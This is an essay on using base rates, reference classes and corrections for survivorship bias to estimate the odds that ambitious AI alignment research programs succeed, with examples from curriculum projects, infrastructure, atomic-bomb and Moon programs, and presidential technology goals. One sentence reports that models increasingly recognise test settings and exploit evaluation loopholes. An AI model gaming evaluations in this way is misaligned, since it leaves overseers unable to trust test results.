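# Reference Classes and Survivorship Bias in Estimating the Odds of Alignment Moonshots

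## Base rates, reference classes and alignment moonshots

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) defines AI alignment as research that tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Developers train a model rather than program its behavior line by line, so it can score well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives several ways this can happen: the inputs change, an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt, the reward doesn't match what the developers wanted, or human oversight fails.

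An alignment moonshot is a research program that aims to solve a large part of the alignment problem outright, with a low or unknown chance of success. Much other alignment work proceeds step by step, fixing faults in current models and then in the next ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a clear example of a moonshot, a team with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date and four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, set out to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and to use them to catch misalignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on a mathematical theory of idealized agents. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up its Safeguarded AI program to seek quantitative safety guarantees.

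Whether a program counts as a moonshot depends more on its goal than on its method. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls it "underwhelmingly unambitious" to push current techniques as far as they will go and then use minimally aligned AI systems to help with the remaining research. OpenAI's team had a similar plan, to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Judged by its goal, that program is plainly a moonshot, even though its method looks incremental. Anyone counting moonshots first has to decide how to classify such programs.

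People who fund alignment moonshots, or think of joining one, need to estimate the odds of success. They can start with the record of other programs. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with the new one, and the base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If 3 of 20 comparable programs reached their goal, the base rate of success is 15%. A prior is the probability of success that the forecaster assigns before weighing the details of the particular program.

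In *Intuitive Prediction*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) distinguished a base rate, which is a kind of data, from a prior, which is whatever someone believes before the next piece of information arrives. The two are easily confused. A base rate can supply a prior, but a prior can also rest on a hunch or on the two or three famous projects that come to mind first.

The choice of prior matters a great deal. Suppose a program has a strong team and good early results, and that this evidence is five times as likely to appear in a program that will succeed as in one that will fail. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds of success by five. A forecaster who started at 50% ends at 83%, and one who started at 0.5% ends at about 2.5%. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty, even though they agree about the evidence.

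Ambitious alignment work tends to bring to mind Apollo and the Manhattan Project, both of which reached their goals. Relying on such examples can lead to survivorship bias, the error caused by leaving failed or abandoned cases out of the sample.

### The curriculum project

In the 1970s Kahneman led a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls asking everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

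Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, to think of other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch and to picture them at the same stage. Fox, whose own guess had been as hopeful as the rest, could think of quite a few. He realized with some embarrassment that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average by comparison.

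The team carried on anyway and took another eight years to finish the book. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

Kahneman and Tversky later named the two ways of forecasting. The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case, such as the chapters already written, the chapters to come and the pace so far, while the outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases. (The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people also use the terms more loosely, for instance to contrast thinking for oneself with taking other people's opinions into account.) Kahneman treats the outside view as an anchor, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the case. He also acknowledges that Fox's survey was informal and that its close match with the eventual eight years was "surely a fluke."

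Several features of the episode matter for moonshots. Fox had the relevant knowledge all along but had not connected it with the team's own prospects. Because Kahneman asked about teams at a comparable stage, the sample included those that later gave up. A question about curricula then in use in schools would have excluded them all. Even so, Fox was relying on memory, and a team that folded quietly is easier to forget than one that published a textbook. If Fox's figure for the failure rate was wrong, it was probably too low.

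The inside view is so optimistic partly because small risks add up. Kahneman and Tversky observed that a building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes, no unusual weather and so on. Each of these problems is unlikely, but a plan has to avoid all of them. With ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%. Planners rarely appreciate how high this combined risk is, because they consider the hazards one at a time, if at all.

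### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, turned the outside view into a routine that planners could follow. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

1. Identify a reference class of past, similar projects. It must be broad enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new project.
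2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on a sufficient number of projects.
3. Place the new project in the distribution, to find its most likely outcome.

For Britain's Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi collected data on 172 finished road projects, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. Costs had overrun forecasts by an average of 20% on roads, 34% on bridges and tunnels and 45% on rail. They used the spread of overruns to calculate the "uplift", the percentage to add to a new project's estimate. Sponsors who want an 80% chance of keeping a rail project within budget should add 57%.

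The first practical use came in October 2004, with a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Arup reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament and thought the estimate had been rigorously prepared. It then applied the 57% uplift to the base cost and got £400 million. The extra £80 million was based on cost overruns in other rail projects, so Arup did not need to predict what specifically would go wrong with this one.

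The details of a case still count for something, and Kahneman and Tversky proposed a formula for how much. The forecaster starts from the class average and moves toward the intuitive estimate by a fraction ρ, the correlation between forecasts of this kind and actual outcomes:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type average 4,000. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, a rough value for ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 8,800 copies. A publisher with no such skill has a ρ of zero and should predict 4,000 for every book of this type, however brilliant the manuscript seems. The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no outcome such as solving alignment, although the formula is for quantities like sales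 and does not carry over exactly. Experts who cannot show a record of telling in advance which research agendas will succeed should stay close to the class average, so their estimates will depend almost entirely on which class they use.

### What the roads have and alignment lacks

Transport suits the method unusually well. In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects (2020) enlarged the classes to 977 roads, 355 rail projects and 117 bridges and tunnels, well above the 20 to 30 similar past projects it judges enough for a useful class. Cost overrun is actual cost divided by estimated cost, minus one, so a bypass and a motorway can be compared on the same scale. Completion is also easy to verify, because a road opens on a known date.

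However, Flyvbjerg built the classes from completed projects. That is the right sample for a treasury that wants to know what a road will cost if it gets built. But Fox told Kahneman both that 40% of teams never finished and that the others took seven to ten years. The road tables have no counterpart to the 40%, which is the figure that matters most for a moonshot.

It would be hard to list even 20 or 30 alignment moonshots, and some of those would be censored cases, meaning that the program is still running at the time of the count and its outcome is unknown. Kahneman and Tversky, who invented the method, anticipated this kind of difficulty. They called some prediction problems "essentially unique", meaning that little or no relevant record exists, and one of their examples was the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukemia. In such cases, they wrote, the expert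 has only the details of the case to go on. Flyvbjerg likewise concedes that new and unfamiliar technologies make a reference class harder to choose.

Base rates still apply to moonshots, even when their planners consider them unique. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a strong tendency to treat problems as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers. Novel projects can also form a reference class of their own. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a RAND Corporation study of 44 "pioneer" chemical plants, which cost on average more than twice their initial estimates. A year after start-up, about half were producing at less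 than 75% of their design capacity. Someone planning a pioneer plant in 1980 could have learned a lot from these plants even if none of them used the same process.

A forecaster with too few alignment programs to form a reference class can borrow cases from other fields, as planners of fusion power do because no fleet of fusion plants exists. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, describe how programs such as Britain's STEP assemble mixed reference classes from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities like CERN, space missions and big transport projects. They call this the only pragmatic route at present, but admit that the pattern of risk in one field may not carry over to another.

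Choosing a reference class is harder for alignment moonshots, which could be compared to large engineering projects, attempts on famous open problems in mathematics, or searches for a drug. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) answers claims of uniqueness in infrastructure forecasting with the standard reply that projects need only be statistically similar. Rail schemes, for example, differ physically and still overrun in much the same pattern. But researchers established that similarity by comparing the outcomes of many finished schemes. Too few alignment programs have finished for anyone to run the same test, so the choice of class rests on argument.

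A base rate also requires counting every case as a success or a failure, which is hard even for the curriculum project, where the team completed a textbook that nobody used. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. That community disagrees about how much remains to be done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in the belief that current strategies were good enough and that there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The article's own position is that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

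No test can settle whether an alignment program has succeeded the way opening day can for a bridge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A program could therefore pass every test its designers set and still have failed.

The starting odds for an alignment moonshot depend on which past programs are counted, and it is hard to know whether the list is complete. Kahneman could ask Fox, who had watched other curriculum teams and could remember some that gave up. For ambitious research programs, someone has to look for the ones that disappeared.

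## How abandoned programs drop out of the comparison

A failed program can be counted decades later only if it left records, a historian or journalist found it worth writing about, and the person making the comparison chose to cite it. Famous successes easily meet all three conditions. Many failures leave few records, and most of the others never attract a historian.

There are many failures to write about. *Von Wasserwerfern und Mikrowellen* (Bauer, 2006), an essay on why innovations fail, cites research which found that in the 1960s even large companies with capable laboratories spent about 85% of their development time on products that never succeeded in the market.

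One of Bauer's own cases shows how a failure can disappear from the record. In the 1970s the West German company Ruhrkohle converted a Dortmund colliery, Hansa, to hydraulic mining, in which water cannon break up the coal and pumps carry it to the surface. The mine opened in November 1977, and newspapers wrote of the rescue of Ruhr coal. But the cannon performed well below expectations, and much of Hansa's coal had the consistency of hard rubber. Ruhrkohle had expected a profit from the start, but within months it reclassified the mine as a research project so that the federal research ministry would cover half the losses. A gas explosion killed eight miners in 1979, and the mine closed the following year. Some supporters still thought the method was sound and blamed the conditions at Hansa. Because the mine had been reclassified as research, anyone who later drew up a list of failed mines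 could easily have left it out.

Later successes can hide earlier failures too. Raytheon put the first microwave oven on the market in 1947. It was the size of a refrigerator and cost $2,000, only a few large kitchens bought one, and the company stopped making it after some years. Japanese firms developed smaller and cheaper ovens from the 1960s, which caught on in the 1980s. A list with one entry per invention counts the microwave oven as a success and leaves out Raytheon's failure, which a list with one entry per attempt would include. People who compare moonshots usually make the first kind of list, with one entry each for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing.

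Historians have long known about the gap. Bauer's *Failed innovations* (2013) recounts that Howard Mumford Jones urged historians of technology in 1959 to study failures, because a history of successes alone makes technical progress look like a straight and rational path. Others repeated the request over the next five decades, but the subject stayed marginal for most of that time. Coopersmith's *The Elephant in the Room* also faults academic history for concentrating on what worked. According to Gooday's *Re-writing the "book of blots"*, however, failure had already become a prominent interest by the late 1990s. Even if Gooday is right, historians of failure choose cases that are interesting to explain, so their books are poor evidence of how many programs fail, though good evidence of how they fail.

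### What forgetting does to the success rate

A short formula gives the size of the distortion. Let p be the true success rate, a the chance that people remember a program that succeeded, and b the chance that they remember one that failed. The share of successes among the programs they remember is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 1,000 programs have a true success rate of 10%, and people remember 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, they remember 90 successes and 45 failures. Successes make up 90 of the 135 remembered programs, or 67%. A forecaster who treated the remembered programs as the whole class would overstate the odds of success almost sevenfold.

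The share of failed programs that reach the final list can be as low as 5% without anyone suppressing anything. This would happen if half of all failed programs left usable records, a fifth of those got a history that outsiders read, and advocates cited half of the programs with such a history.

Only the ratio of a to b affects the estimated success rate. If people forgot successes and failures at the same rate, the list would be shorter, but its success rate would still be right on average. The odds of success on the list are the true odds multiplied by a/b. In the example, a/b is 18, so true odds of 1 to 9 appear as 2 to 1. The table keeps a at 90% and compares two values of b.

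| True success rate | Share of successes if people remember 5% of failures | Share if they remember 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 2% |
| 5% | 49% | 9% |
| 10% | 67% | 17% |
| 50% | 95% | 64% |

A forecaster who knew how much more likely successes are than failures to be listed could correct the estimated success rate, but only if the list contains some failures. A sample of only Apollo and the Manhattan Project gives a success rate of 100%, whether the true rate is 50% or 1%.

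### The traits that survivors share

Leaving out failures also distorts beliefs about why programs succeed. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, by the management scholar Jerker Denrell (2003), explains how this happens among companies. The companies anyone can observe are the ones left after a large fraction of the original population has been eliminated. Books and the business press narrow the sample further by concentrating on the successful ones. In such a sample, a risky practice can seem to improve performance even when it has no effect on average.

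Suppose a hundred firms each bet everything on one product, and half of them gain 20% while the other half lose 20%. Another hundred firms diversify and all break even. Both strategies have an average return of zero. But if the losing firms close, an observer will find fifty focused firms that gained 20% and a hundred diversified firms that gained nothing, and will probably recommend focus.

Denrell expects some practices, including concentrating resources, to look better among survivors than they really are. People tend to admire Apollo and the Manhattan Project for putting money and talent into a single goal. That may have been a good idea, but the survivors would look the same if it made no difference to the average result.

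Denrell first had the idea at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs, according to Krakovsky's (2004) profile of the research for Stanford's business school. The speaker described these entrepreneurs as unusually persistent and good at winning over skeptics. Denrell thought the same qualities were necessary "in order to fail spectacularly", since losing a lot of other people's money on a bad idea also takes persistence and charm. Some experts on best practice told Denrell they hadn't looked at failures because they were "interested in success". Denrell thought more data would not fully solve the problem, because people describe the same decision as visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't.

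Writing about moonshots has the same difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* notes that a select few efforts "jump to mind", namely Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project, and that all of them had a goal anyone could define. The essay also discusses the Human Brain Project, which failed despite having an equally clear goal. It set out to simulate the entire human brain on a computer and ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without doing so.

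The Federation attributes this to the lack of a clear method, and notes that scientists had warned from the beginning that the technology did not exist. But it also reports that many researchers criticized the Human Genome Project at its launch because existing sequencing methods could not scale up to the task. That project made better sequencing technology its first goal, which may be the real difference between the two, but three successes and one failure are too few cases to tell.

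If a trait is more common in a representative sample of successes than among all attempts, then by Bayes' theorem programs with that trait succeed more often than programs without it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) point out that success stories rarely meet the conditions for this inference, because writers select cases that both succeeded and have the trait in question. In the paper's illustration, four of five hand-picked successes share a trait, but only six of all 17 successes have it, and it is more common among the failures than among the successes. For moonshots, nobody knows how common clear goals or strong leaders were among all the programs ever started. Even if someone did, the inference would show only that a trait raises the odds of success, not what the overall success rate is.

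An experiment by Lifchits and colleagues suggests that forecasters who know Apollo is a hand-picked example still won't discount it enough. Participants saw five startups that had reached a billion-dollar valuation. Each company had at least one founder who finished college and one who dropped out, so the researchers could show one group only the graduates and another only the dropouts from the same five companies. Participants had to confirm that they understood the examples were selective. They then bet, with a dollar at stake, on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, drawn from a representative database, had founded such a company.

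Among the 1,317 participants who passed the comprehension checks, 87% of those who had seen graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. Most people in every group said they were at least fairly confident. The paper acknowledges that a forced choice between two options may exaggerate the shift in beliefs, and betting on startups differs from estimating the odds of a research program. On the other hand, participants saw only a table of names, and Apollo may sway people more because they know it through films, speeches and photographs.

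### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Advocates make the last selection when they choose which histories to cite, and they constantly cite the Manhattan Project. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein reports that he set up a news alert and found that someone called for a new one almost every week. The causes included cancer, AIDS, fusion power, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and protecting Manhattan itself from rising seas. In books scanned by Google, the phrases "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project" were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell.

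The habit has spread to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) argued for such a project, and an article in the Las Vegas Review-Journal called for one for AI alignment. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a similar program to develop artificial general intelligence. Chessen and Martell (2025) objected that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model and proposed Apollo instead. A year after the commission's report, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to federal scientific data. The order calls the race for dominance in AI "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, whose headline compares the mission to Apollo. In September 2026 Ukraine's former defense minister,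 Mykhailo Fedorov, told a technology conference that the country needed a new Manhattan Project to create an army of ground robots (Livingstone 2026, *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*).

Wellerstein objects that people who invoke the Manhattan Project usually mean little more than a big government investment. The real project was secret, so nobody could have called for it in public. Its backers guessed that it would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. Around 80% of the money went to the factories that made uranium and plutonium, and only 4% to Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked. In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar writes that physicists had worked out the essentials of the theory by the summer of 1942, and that the rest was mostly engineering.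 Small research groups had done the open-ended science in the 1930s, before the project began.

If that is right, the Manhattan Project's success is partly due to an earlier round of selection. Governments rarely pay for factories on that scale until the underlying science looks promising, and ideas that fail in the laboratory never get that far. Programs that reach construction will therefore succeed more often than programs at the stage of many alignment agendas, when nobody yet knows whether the idea works.

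Wellerstein also asks why people so seldom invoke the War on Cancer, a national American research effort of the 1970s with a goal that everyone understood. The likely reason is that cancer still kills many people, so the campaign looks like a failure, even though doctors can now treat many cancers that they once could not. That judgment may be unfair, but it helps explain why people leave the War on Cancer out of the comparison but include Apollo.

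### The rival programs

People who call for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo program rarely mention that both had rivals. At least six programs in five countries worked toward an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and two countries tried to land people on the Moon in the 1960s.

| Program | Result |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (United States) | Tested a bomb in July 1945 |
| Tube Alloys (Britain) | Merged into the American effort from 1943; Britain tested its own bomb in 1952 |
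| Soviet atomic project | Tested a bomb in 1949, with help from espionage |
| Uranium Club (Germany) | Never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction |
| Ni-Go (Japanese army) | Never enriched a useful amount of uranium |
| F-Go (Japanese navy) | Was still designing its equipment when the war ended |
| Apollo (United States) | Landed two astronauts on the Moon in July 1969 |
| N1-L3 (Soviet Union) | Lost all four of its giant rockets in test launches; ended in 1974 |

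Of the six bomb programs, one had a weapon before the war ended, a success rate of 17%. Counting bombs built after the war raises the figure to three in six, if Britain's postwar bomb counts as a success for Tube Alloys. One could also argue for excluding some programs. According to Wellerstein, the Germans only explored the question and never committed the people or money that a real production program would have needed. Japan's two efforts were smaller still. Excluding those three programs and counting postwar bombs raises the success rate to 100%.

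Removing half-hearted programs can also remove failures, since a program can be half-hearted because it is going badly. German officials held back in 1942 partly because they doubted that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. For a forecaster judging the program's chances at its start in 1939, early abandonment was one of the ways it could fail, but a historian looking back may see no serious attempt.

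The Soviet crewed lunar program nearly vanished from the public record. The country's leadership approved a landing in 1964, and engineers built the N1, a rocket about as tall as the Saturn V that carried the Apollo crews. It failed on every launch between 1969 and 1972. One N1 fell back and wrecked its launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. Soviet officials denied for years that they had been racing to land anyone on the Moon, and the program became public knowledge only in 1989. For two decades, a forecaster who relied on what governments admitted would have counted one crewed landing program and one success.

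Adding the rivals corrects only part of the bias. Historians looked for other bomb and Moon programs because someone had built a bomb and someone had reached the Moon, so all of these programs had goals that turned out to be achievable. A program with an impossible or premature goal has no successful rival to lead historians to it. The United States spent about fifteen years and a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which never flew. President Kennedy canceled it in March 1961, two months before asking Congress for a Moon landing. To find programs like this one, a researcher needs a sampling frame, which is a list or rule that determines which programs count, ideally set before anyone looks at how they ended.

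### Failures that people remember

Well-remembered failures can also bias the comparison in the other direction, making success look rarer than it is. Bauer says that the world sooner or later forgets most flops, but also names several that Germans remember well, including Growian, a giant wind turbine, and Cargolifter, a company that planned to carry freight by airship. Physics World's *Exercising caution in the face of techno optimism* reviews a book by the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil, who picks a handful of infamous inventions that caused harm, fell short of their promises or never arrived. A reader who got all their examples from Smil would put the success rate of ambitious technology close to zero.

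Some successes attract little attention. Veterinarians eradicated rinderpest, a virus that had killed cattle for centuries, and international bodies declared the work complete in 2011, but politicians do not cite the campaign as a model when they promise new programs. Successes can also drop out of the comparison when people start calling them something else. Some philosophers say this happens in their field, where a problem stops being called philosophy once it is solved.

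The formula also covers these cases. If people remember 40% of failures and only 20% of successes, a true success rate of 10% looks like about 5%. The bias lowers the apparent success rate instead of raising it whenever people remember a larger share of failures (b) than of successes (a).

Which of the two is larger probably depends on the size of the program and on who is making the list. A billion-euro failure like the Human Brain Project is hard to forget, at least for a while, unless a government hides it, as the Soviet Union did. A research group of ten people that closes may leave only a web page. Advocates favor successes as precedents and critics favor fiascos as warnings, so both tend to skip programs that ended in a respectable partial result, which could well be the most common outcome.

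## Building a sample that includes the failures

Building a sampling frame means deciding which programs count, finding a record made when the programs began, and following every program on it to the end. Each step involves a choice that can change the estimated success rate.

### Deciding what to count

Each entry in the sample can be a goal, a program or a team. The wartime atomic bomb is one success out of one if the entries are goals, but one out of six if they are programs. The first American satellite shows the difference between goals and teams. The White House announced in 1955 that the United States would launch a satellite, and the government gave the job to a Navy team. The team's Vanguard rocket exploded on the pad in December 1957, and the country reached its goal eight weeks later when an Army team put Explorer 1 into orbit.

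Someone estimating whether anyone will solve alignment needs the success rate for goals. A funder considering a single research agenda needs the success rate for programs, which is usually lower because several programs may pursue the same goal and only one has to reach it.

The next step is to write an entry rule that uses only facts someone could have known on the day a program started. "Historically important research programs" is a bad rule, since people decide what was important after they know how it turned out. A rule based on a date, a sum of money or an official document is safer. Matt Hourihan, an analyst of science budgets, told Inside Science that "what characterizes a moonshot is the resources, not the big goals", which suggests setting a minimum budget. A minimum budget is easy to apply, but it would exclude a program run by a dozen people on a small grant.

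A sample can be chosen using facts known at launch and still lose its failures later, as happens in Flyvbjerg's road tables. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) covers 274 hydroelectric dams, with estimated costs taken at the decision to build and actual costs taken at the start of commercial operation. A dam abandoned half-built never reaches commercial operation, so it has no actual cost to record.

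The cases should come from a source that recorded program launches, preferably one compiled before the outcomes were known. Government budgets are useful because a new program often gets its own line when it starts. An agency's portfolio can serve the same purpose. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) reviewed 23 years of nuclear programs at the US Department of Energy and found at least partial success in two projects. None of the larger development efforts had put a new reactor design into service in the United States. A history of nuclear power organized around working reactors would probably omit most of them.

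Lists of open problems in mathematics can also provide a sample that includes failures. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. This sample includes unsolved problems, but Wikipedia's editors chose them in retrospect, and Bergal notes that an old conjecture may be more likely to be remembered if someone solved it. David Hilbert's list of 23 problems avoids this bias because he drew it up in 1900, without knowing which ones would be solved.

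### Deciding what counts as success

Whoever builds the sample also has to define success before looking up the outcomes. The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles, which President Clinton announced with the three big American carmakers in 1993, shows why. Its best-known goal was a family car that could travel 80 miles on a gallon of fuel, three times as far as a typical 1994 sedan. The carmakers were to show concept cars by 2000 and production prototypes by 2004.

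According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (2003), all three automakers had concept cars by February 2000, and each car got at least 70 miles per gallon. But one would have cost about $7,500 more than the sedan it was based on, and mass production looked unlikely. In January 2002 the next administration replaced the partnership with a fuel cell program. The partnership counts as a success if the test is a working car with very high mileage, but not if the test is an 80-mpg production prototype.

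The partnership also had two vaguer goals, which were even harder to judge. One was to make American manufacturing more competitive. The National Academy of Sciences saw significant progress on it, while Congress's audit office, the GAO, questioned whether anyone could yet assess the effect. Vague goals let coders find success or failure as they please, so it is better to exclude them at the start.

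When a program is judged matters for the same reason. A researcher could judge each program at its own deadline, or all of them a fixed number of years after launch. Waiting longer can only add successes, so samples with different waiting times are not comparable.

Someone who does not know what the study is testing should then code the outcomes. A coder who expects moonshots to fail will probably mark the 70-mpg cars as a failure, and one who admires moonshots may mark them as a success. One person can copy the goal and deadline from the launch document, and two others can code the result separately. Their disagreements show how much the success rate depends on judgment.

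### Programs that are still running

Censored cases need separate treatment. Counting them as failures is premature, but leaving them out discards the fact that they have gone several years without succeeding. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and in 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, explain the calculation. Each time the event of interest occurs, the researcher works out what fraction of the cases still under observation did not have it, and multiplies these fractions together:

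S(t) = product of (nⱼ − dⱼ) / nⱼ over all event times up to t

Here nⱼ is the number of cases under observation just before the event, and dⱼ is the number that had it. If the event is success, S(t) is the estimated share of programs that have not succeeded after t years. Take five imaginary programs:

| Program | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Succeeded in year 2 |
| B | Began three years ago and is still running |
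| C | Gave up in year 4 |
| D | Succeeded in year 5 |
| E | Began ten years ago and is still running |

In year 2, one of the five programs in the count succeeds, so the fraction that has not succeeded is 4/5. B leaves the count after year 3 because its later outcome is unknown. C stays in the count as a program that will never succeed. When D succeeds in year 5, the count consists of C, D and E, so the next fraction is 2/3. Multiplying the two fractions gives an estimated 8/15, or 53%, chance of not succeeding within ten years, so the estimated chance of success is 47%.

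Simpler methods give different answers. Counting two successes out of five programs gives 40%, but treats B as a failure after only three years. Counting only the three finished programs gives 67%, but ignores E's ten years without success.

C needs particular care. The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to the outcome, so that cases which leave observation have the same prospects as those which stay. In one example, D'Arrigo and colleagues follow ten intensive-care patients to see how many die of cardiovascular disease, and they treat a patient who died of cancer as censored. If a researcher did the same with C, only D and E would be left in year 5, and the estimated chance of success would rise to 60%. That figure would be right only if C, had it carried on, would have done as well as the others. Sponsors often give up on a program because it is going badly, so the assumption is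 usually wrong. (Keeping C in the count gives the exact answer here because B had already left. Larger samples need a related method, competing-risks analysis, which tracks success and abandonment together.)

The estimator also assumes that cases have the same prospects whether they enter early or late, which is doubtful for programs spread over eighty years. Bergal applied it to the Wikipedia conjectures and fitted a curve with a half-life of 117 years. The curve implies that a conjecture from 1800 and one from 2000 were equally likely to be solved in their first decade.

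### Programs that nobody listed

Any source will miss some programs, but a second source lets researchers estimate how many. Biologists devised this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch is already marked.

Suppose one researcher looks for failed programs in government budgets and another looks in old trade magazines. Twelve programs appear in both sources, 18 only in the budgets and 8 only in the magazines. The magazines therefore mention 20 failed programs, of which the budgets include 12, or 60%. If the budgets include 60% of all failed programs, their 30 entries imply a total of 50. The researchers have found 38, so about 12 are missing from both lists. The same answer comes from a formula:

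missing from both = (only on the first list × only on the second list) / on both lists = (18 × 8) / 12 = 12

A common correction for small samples adds one to the number on both lists, which lowers the estimate to about 11.

If the researchers also found ten successes, all of them in both sources, the success rate in their combined list would be 10 in 48, or 21%. Adding the 12 missing failures lowers it to 10 in 60, or 17%. They need to estimate successes and failures separately, because the method assumes that every case has the same chance of being listed.

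It also assumes that the two lists are independent, and they seldom are. In *Estimating undiagnosed dementia in England using capture recapture techniques*, Mukadam, Marston and colleagues (2025) compared family doctors' records with hospital records and estimated that the two together included 42% of older people with dementia in 1997 and 84% in 2018. But hospitals write to a patient's doctor, so a diagnosis in one set of records tends to appear in the other. This overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are. In the early years, the study's estimates of dementia prevalence were less than half of what population surveys had found.

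Lists of research programs have the same weakness, since journalists often learn about programs from government announcements. A well-publicized program will be on both lists and an obscure one on neither, so the estimate of missing failures is best treated as a minimum. Testing whether the two lists are independent requires a third source, according to *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*.

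### Technology goals announced by US presidents

The technology goals of American presidents make a convenient example because presidents announce them publicly on known dates. The tally here is only an illustration, based on a single pass through accessible sources with no blind coding.

Each entry in the sample is a goal. A goal is included if a president or the White House publicly announced it in 1940 or later, it was new and technical, and it had a deadline or a budget of its own within a year. It counts as a success if the United States achieved it as stated and met the date planned at launch, if there was one.

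Applying the rule to whole speeches brings in goals that most people have forgotten. President Kennedy's address to Congress on May 25, 1961, reprinted in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, is famous for the goal of a Moon landing, but Kennedy also asked for an additional $23 million for a nuclear rocket called Rover, $50 million for communications satellites and $75 million for weather satellites. *Presidential Visions for Space Exploration* (Wall, 2021) covers several other space programs, and government reports cover energy and cars.

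| Announced | Goal | What happened | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955, Eisenhower | A scientific satellite during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 | Explorer 1 reached orbit in January 1958 | Yes |
| 1961, Kennedy | An astronaut on the Moon and back by the end of the decade | Apollo 11 did it in July 1969 | Yes |
| 1961, Kennedy | The Rover nuclear rocket | Ended in 1973 without a flight | No |
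| 1961, Kennedy | Worldwide communications by satellite | Global coverage by 1969 | Yes |
| 1961, Kennedy | A worldwide weather satellite system | In operation from 1966 | Yes |
| 1963, Kennedy | A supersonic airliner better than any foreign rival | Congress stopped the money in 1971 | No |
| 1965, Johnson | A crewed military laboratory in orbit, with a first crew in 1968 | Nixon canceled it in June 1969 | No |
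| 1970, Nixon | A virtually pollution-free car within five years | No such car by 1975 | No |
| 1972, Nixon | The space shuttle | First flew in 1981, about three years late | Late |
| 1979, Carter | New fuels and other measures to replace 2.5 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1990 | The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to pay for the fuel plants, ended in 1986 | No |
| 1983, Reagan | A shield against nuclear missiles | Never fully developed or deployed | No |
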